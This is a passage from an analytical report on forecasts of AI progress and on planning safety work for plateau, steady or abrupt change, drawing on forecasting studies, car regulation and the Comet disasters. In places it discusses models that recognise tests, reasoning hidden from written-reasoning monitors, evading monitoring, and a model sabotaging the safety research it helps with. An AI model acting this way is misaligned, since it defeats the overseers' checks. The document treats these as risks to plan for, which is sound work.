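A sign's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the trend is about to end, divided by the probability of seeing it if the trend will continue. The ratios below are illustrative, because there are too few past cases to measure them. The event being forecast is a lasting slowdown by December 2028 for any reason, including a shortage of chips or money. For simplicity, the whole 22% is treated as the chance of a slowdown, which is equivalent to odds of about 2 to 7, or 0.286.

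Time horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months. A trend that will end within two years can easily show no slowdown yet, so suppose the probability of seeing this growth is 60% if the trend will end in that time and 90% if it won't. The ratio of 0.67 lowers the odds of an end within two years to 0.19, or a 16% chance.

The supply of compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, too slowly to support the old 4-fold growth in training runs for long. Suppose the probability of seeing this gap is 65% if a slowdown is near and 50% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.3, which raises the odds of a near slowdown to 0.25, or a 20% chance.

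| Calculation | Chance of a lasting slowdown by December 2028 |
|---|---|
| Rule alone, trend dated from 2019 | 22% |
| After both signs | 20% |
| As above, but counting the ECI and AECI as two more separate signs | 10% |
| After both signs, trend dated from April 2024 | 39% |
| After both signs, then three new models in a row at half the forecast time horizon | 71% |

The third row repeats the time-horizon ratio for two measures that share most of its evidence, and this double counting alone halves the result. The choice of starting date has an even larger effect. Estimates from perhaps 10% to 40% are therefore reasonable, but near-certainty in either direction is not.

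In the last row, the probability of three such misses is 50% if the trend is ending and 5% if it is not, which gives a ratio of 10. Three new leading models could come out within a few months, so this estimate could change quickly.

### Forecasts with dates

The most aggressive recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

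Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put the chance of a superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Their biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that speedup by November had been less than 4%.

If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, the figure falls to 1.4 or lower and the surprise is much smaller. The group checked its forecast with several other methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But some of those methods also start from METR's estimate, and others use Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity, so their agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to.

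The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May, months before METR's work at Anthropic. It asked when commercial AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

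Multiplying the experts' 80% by a quarter gives about a 20% chance by 2039. The AI Futures Project gave roughly two to three times that chance to an even harder milestone by 2028. The cost limit and the need for a commercial product might explain a few years of the difference, but not decades. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that its long-term dates are too late. Its median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected 8-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, or one roughly every 20 months, whereas METR had measured a doubling time of about four months for the 50% horizon. The experts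 were in effect predicting a severe slowdown that had shown no sign of starting.

The AI Futures Project's record is also a reason for caution. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, three of its researchers moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025, and two of the three moved theirs earlier in 2026. A forecast that shifts by a year or more after one report will probably shift again.

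Governments have mostly preferred scenarios without probabilities. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, describe four, based on evidence up to October 2025:

| Scenario | Length of task that AI can do in 2030, in human working time |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Hours |
| Progress slows | Hours or days |
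| Progress continues | About a month, for many professional tasks on a computer |
| Progress accelerates | AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own |

The experts they consulted mostly expected something between the second and third scenarios, but considered a wide range plausible. On task length alone, the first scenario is already out of date, because METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a week. If a plateau began today, AI could already handle tasks at least as long as those in the OECD's "slows" scenario for 2030. But the scenarios also cover reliability, memory and robotics, where models may be further behind. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI could also advance quickly until 2027 and then stall, so a plateau could begin from a much higher level than the first scenario describes.

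*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, groups five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off, again without estimating their likelihoods. Two of them involve a slowdown. In one, people adopt AI slowly and security measures contain most of the harm. In the other, called "Open Frontier", AI spreads widely and causes considerable disruption even though the best models are improving slowly. That outcome is plausible given the catching-up described earlier, because a stall among the leaders would give everyone else time to reach their level.

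## Planning safety work for each pattern

Safety planners have to spend money and write rules before they know whether AI will plateau, improve steadily or change abruptly. In the car industry, rules came late, after the product had settled, and the first jet airliner failed in a new way.

### Cars and the Comet

The United States passed its first general car safety law, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, in 1966. That was 43 years after Dodge brought out the closed steel body. By then cars were so alike that officials could write exact tests for them. One early standard allows the steering column to move no more than 5 inches towards the driver when a car hits a barrier at 30 miles an hour. Such a rule is useful only if all cars, including next year's, have a steering column in front of the driver.

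The law's effect is hard to see in the overall trend. American road deaths per 100 million miles fell from more than 20 in the early 1920s to 5.5 in 1966 and about 1.1 in 2019. The rate fell by roughly 3% a year both before and after the law. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the government's road safety agency, instead estimated the effect of each piece of equipment separately. In 2015 he calculated that safer vehicles had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. But installing the belts was not enough. New cars had them in the front seats from 1968, yet only about 14% of people wore them in 1983, just before states began to require it.

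Once a design has settled, rules can be precise and last a long time, which is an argument for waiting. But more than a million Americans died on the roads between 1923 and 1966, and some of the remedies, such as the seat belts pilots had worn since about the First World War, did not depend on the car's design.

The comparison with AI fails because AI's dangers grow faster. A car from 1966 was faster than one from 1926 but was dangerous in the same ways. Language models have kept one basic architecture since 2017, yet they have gone from writing a few plausible sentences to finishing a week's work. A settled design would therefore not give AI regulators forty years in which the risks stay much the same.

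In 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in passenger service. It flew much higher than piston airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The airline BOAC grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes, many of them to prevent fire and engine failure, the causes that earlier experience suggested. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

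Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin split after about 3,060 flights, real and simulated, because the metal had cracked from fatigue near the corner of a window. The two lost aircraft had made about 1,290 and 900 flights. De Havilland had put a test section of the cabin through at least 16,000 pressure cycles without a failure, but it had earlier overloaded that section to prove its strength. The overload had permanently stretched the metal at the weak points, which made the section last far longer than an ordinary Comet's cabin.

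The Comet is good evidence for testing a new design afresh, under its own conditions and on samples that earlier tests have not altered. An AI company that judges a model by a safety test from the model's training data makes a mistake similar to testing an altered sample. Unlike metal in a test tank, though, a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. BOAC could also ground its whole Comet fleet in a day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

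### If AI plateaus

In a plateau, safety methods that depend on today's design would keep their value. Researchers could spend five years learning to interpret the inner workings of one kind of network, and that kind would still be in use at the end. Long projects like this are the best thing to fund in this case, because their main risk is that the design is replaced before they finish, which is unlikely in a plateau.

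The most advanced abilities would also spread, because open-weight models are only months behind the leaders and would catch up during a long stall. Controls on a handful of leading companies would protect less and less. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that some developers release models without safeguards and that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from others, especially open-weight ones. Regulation would have to shift from the training of models to how people use them.

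Much of the harm in a plateau could come from ordinary adoption. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a supplier of hospital software. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. That kind of failure can spread without better models, as more hospitals buy the ones that exist. So the priorities for regulation would be testing products where they are used and setting clear liability for when they fail.

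Limits on training and plans for a sudden leap could wait, but they should be kept, because a stall can end, as it did for gas-discharge lamps after almost two decades. During a stall in training, companies could also still buy better results by letting a model work longer on each problem. The strongest performance would then go to whoever could pay for it, and rules about training would not cover it.

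### If AI improves steadily

Steady improvement is the easiest pattern to plan for, because a planner can set tests and thresholds ahead of the trend. Suppose a safeguard takes time T to put in place, the time horizon doubles every D months, and models become dangerous in some respect at a horizon of H. The work has to start when the horizon reaches

warning level = H / 2^(T/D)

If H is 160 hours, about a month of work, and the safeguard takes six months, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a warning level of about 50 hours. That is a little above the week or so that METR found for GPT-6 Astra using its longer tasks. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the warning level would be 16 hours, which the leading models have already passed. A prudent planner would therefore assume a faster pace than the present one when setting the level, and accept some false alarms.

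Tests need the same allowance. A set of tasks that takes six months to build and has to last a year must still be hard 18 months from now. Five doublings would raise the horizon from 40 hours to 1,280, so the set should include tasks that take a person about eight months of full-time work. Few organizations can afford to time people on such tasks, which is a reason to fund building the tests now and to share the cost.

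The timing of a warning depends on what the tests measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between how well models do on automatically checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected every paper. A threshold based on checkable tasks could therefore give a timely warning about hacking, where an attack either works or fails, but a very early one about research that needs judgment.

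The regulation that suits this pattern is mostly about access and timing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the principles that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants in AI legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with an employee's access. These evaluators could see a trend in unreleased models months before the public does. Rules for architectures that nobody uses yet can wait, as long as someone tracks how many new models adopt them.

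### If the design or method changes abruptly

After a discontinuity, evidence from old models may not carry over to new ones. A rule from statistics shows how much could be lost. If a model goes through n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. After 30,000 clean trials on one family of models, a company can say that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If it then changes the design and runs 300 new trials, all clean, it can say only that the rate is below 1 in 100. The older trials count only to the extent that the new model resembles the old one in whatever causes the failure, a resemblance that the Comet's engineers misjudged.

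Developers should repeat their safety tests whenever they change the design in a way that could matter. Such changes include replacing attention, adopting a training method that sharply improves results, as reinforcement learning did in 2024, and letting a model's parameters keep changing after release. A numerical trigger, such as a time horizon twice the forecast for the model's release date, would catch changes that developers keep secret.

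Re-testing requires evaluators with spare time. A team that spends four weeks on each of nine major models a year works 36 weeks. If a new method triples the testing each model needs, the team has 108 weeks of work, and it may not be able to spread that out because other developers can adopt the method quickly. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all released reasoning models within about five months of o1-preview. Spare evaluators are the main thing to fund under this pattern, even though they look wasteful in every year without a discontinuity.

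Some of the change would still reach the public slowly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits the pace of development. A system that drives cars or books travel has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures, and people may not be willing to be exposed to them. This delay would give regulators of consumer products some time. It would give much less to anyone worried about how an AI company uses a new model in its own research, where the company is the only user. Regulation for this pattern should start before release, with a duty to report a major design change and re-test before wide internal use. Detailed product rules can wait until the new design has settled.

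### Which safety tools depend on the present design

| Tool | What it relies on | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The model does its hard thinking in text that people can follow | Layers that run many times per token; reasoning that never becomes text |
| Interpretability of transformers | Researchers know what each part of the network does | Hybrid layers; parameters that change after release |
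| Compute thresholds | Training compute is a fair guide to ability | Better algorithms; more compute spent when the model runs |
| Limits on pretraining loss | Models learn mainly by predicting the next token | Gains from RL; models that generate text another way |
| Capability tests | Only the results on each task | Tests that are too easy; models that recognize a test |
| Incident reporting | People notice harm and report it | Fear of blame; no one to report to |
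| Backups, software repair, disease surveillance | Nothing about the model | Attacks that come faster than repairs |

The work in the first four rows depends on today's design or training method, and the work in the last two doesn't depend on either. Capability tests come in between, since any kind of model can be given the same task, but a new kind may need different tools and prompts to perform at its full ability.

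Reading a model's written reasoning works because a transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each token. To think for longer, it has to write something down, which people or other programs can read. Looped models weaken this limit. GLM-5.4 goes through its 28 middle layers twice, which makes 106 layers of calculation per token. If it went through them 20 times, it would do 610, and it could do far more of its work without writing it down. Few open models loop in this way yet, but the number could grow without any new invention.

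Interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behavior from its internal numbers. In ordinary attention, a researcher can look up how much weight the network gave to each earlier token. The linear-attention and state-space layers in a third of the newest open models don't store these per-token weights. Other tools work on more architectures. For example, researchers could train a small program to recognize a pattern in the numbers passing between layers in most architectures, though they would have to retrain it for each model.

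How well compute thresholds work depends less on the transformer than on how efficiently companies train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, falling below the EU threshold after about 15 months. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models already took far less than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心. Regulators can lower a threshold every year, but it will then cover more and more small developers.

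### Pacing development by loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November, he wanted companies to use them to decide when to stop training. Under his proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", defined by log-perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to train past each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the programs that monitor written reasoning. He expects models to get better at noticing tests and today's main methods of checking them to become less effective, so in his view the tools in the first rows of the table will weaken even if the architecture stays the same.

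A limit based on loss has advantages. Loss is a single number that developers can measure early, before a model has learned to use tools or hide its abilities, and it does not depend on how much of the research AI did. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he offers to work on shared measures. But 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") sets out his three objections to using it as the limit.

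First, loss misses what RL adds, so it can rank two models in the wrong order. A loss limit of 0.89 at the start of 2025 would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, and let through the more capable o3, at 0.902. This is a serious weakness for anyone worried about discontinuities, because the clearest one in recent years, the arrival of reasoning models, did not change OpenAI's loss.

His second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case, a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. A quieter trick would work nearly as well. Take a model with a true loss of 0.69, and suppose its developer makes it treat one token in a hundred as almost impossible, with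 a probability of 0.0001. The measured loss becomes

0.99 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 9.21 = 0.775

and the model now appears weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761. Auditors who could read the training code would probably catch this. They would find it harder to judge a company that had an honest reason to train on something other than next-token prediction.

Third, Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies towards RL, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and says there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan works for a competitor, but his first objection rests partly on OpenAI's own loss figures, and Pachocki had already conceded that loss doesn't measure progress outside pretraining.

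Common limits on training also raise practical difficulties. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's software cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token and would bring it closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for. In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman raises the harder problem that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume training. He would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models.

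A pause can also lead to a sudden jump in AI progress when it ends. Lorica summarizes Anthropic's point that companies could use a pause to find better training methods. If chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates, a company that stopped at a limit for a year could then train its next model with about 15 times the effective compute, all in one step. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and say that nearly every way of slowing AI creates one. They still support the proposal because a delay gives more time for safety work, even if companies later make up some of the lost progress. They would support it more strongly if it also limited unused algorithmic progress and named a third party to judge compliance.

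Kaplan's alternative is to track three more things alongside loss: how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these with Amodei's proposal that a company not use a newly trained frontier model to build stronger AI for some time after its training ends. The delay would directly target the feedback from AI to AI research, which could continue under a limit on loss. But it would be harder for outsiders to verify, since they would have to know what a company's staff and agents are doing.

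### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defenses in which alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend, is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and say it must become central. Resilience here means society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whichever model causes it.

Their argument does not depend on a plateau. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available, so they doubt that controlling a few companies will be enough. They also think the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. They accept that slowing the pace can buy time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

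*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts measures into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. A hospital facing AI-assisted hacking, for example, could avoid some attacks by replacing old software, defend against others by cutting off infected machines quickly, and remedy the damage from the rest by restoring patient records from backups. The hospital can take all these steps without knowing whether the attacker's model is a transformer, and the backups would also protect its records against other losses, such as a fire.

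Governments could do most of this without unusual powers, but they have been slow to fund it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* examines this reluctance and argues against restricting what companies may release. One likely cause is that people don't notice the outbreaks or blackouts that a successful defense prevents, so nobody gets credit for preventing them.

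Resilience has two weaknesses. First, if institutions change slowly, they will also be slow to build defenses, while an attacker can download a new model without anyone's permission. A jump in AI hacking ability could put every poorly maintained hospital network at risk within days, and the repairs could take years. Second, resilience is a weak answer to a harm that starts inside an AI company, such as a model sabotaging the safety research it is helping with, because the rest of society would not yet know about the threat. These weaknesses are better reasons to combine resilience with some control over the most advanced development than to neglect resilience.

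### What each mistake would cost

The table below adds up the safety spending and the harm each plan fails to prevent, for three plans under each pattern. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are illustrative. The last column uses a 20% chance of a plateau, which is close to the earlier worked estimate of a lasting slowdown by the end of 2028, and guesses of 65% for steady improvement and 15% for a jump.

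| Plan made for | AI plateaus | AI improves steadily | AI jumps | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plateau | 1 | 10 | 60 | 15.7 |
| Steady improvement | 3 | 3 | 30 | 7.1 |
| A jump | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8.6 |

A planner who expects a plateau and gets a jump loses 60 instead of 12, because the tests are out of date, the evaluators have moved to other jobs and the rules cover the wrong thing. A planner who expects a jump and gets a plateau loses 8 instead of 1. That loss includes idle staff, delayed products and reduced trust after the warnings prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that drastic measures could make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

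On these numbers, planning only for a plateau beats planning for steady improvement only if a plateau is more than 78% likely, even if a jump is impossible. With a 5% chance of a jump, that threshold rises to about 91%. The evidence doesn't support anything close to that much confidence in a plateau. The choice between planning for steady improvement and preparing fully for a jump is much closer. Preparing for a jump is better once its probability exceeds about 22%. If the harm from a jump under the steady plan were 45 instead of 30, the threshold would fall to 13%, and the jump plan would win at the 15% assumed here. Reasonable people could disagree about both the harm and the probability.

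They could agree on measures that are worth their cost in every column, because for those the probabilities don't matter:

| Measure | In a plateau | In steady improvement | In a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Finds failures as adoption spreads | Shows whether thresholds are in the right place | Gives the first evidence of a new kind of failure |
| Repairing software, keeping backups | Protects against misuse of common models | Reduces harm as attacks improve | Limits the damage before anyone understands it |
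| Protecting unreleased models from theft | Delays the spread of the strongest models | Preserves the time that thresholds buy | Keeps a new method from spreading untested |
| Evaluators with inside access | Check that the stall is real | Measure the trend early | See the change before release |
| A duty to re-test after a design change | Costs almost nothing | Costs little | Replaces evidence that no longer applies |

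Incident reporting is probably the cheapest of these, and the Comet shows why it should be public. The official inquiry published its findings on fatigue, so other manufacturers could learn from them without losing an aircraft of their own. AI companies have less reason to be so open, since describing a failure can reveal how a model was trained. A regulator could collect the full reports and publish only the kind of failure and the conditions that produced it.

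The table should leave out limits on loss, because they could make a later jump larger and nobody has agreed on what evidence would justify lifting them. It should include publishing loss figures, which would help confirm the stall in a plateau and help set thresholds under steady improvement. In a jump, the figures would show whether the change came from pretraining or from somewhere else. Pachocki admits that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that disadvantage shrinks if every leading company publishes its loss on the same text.
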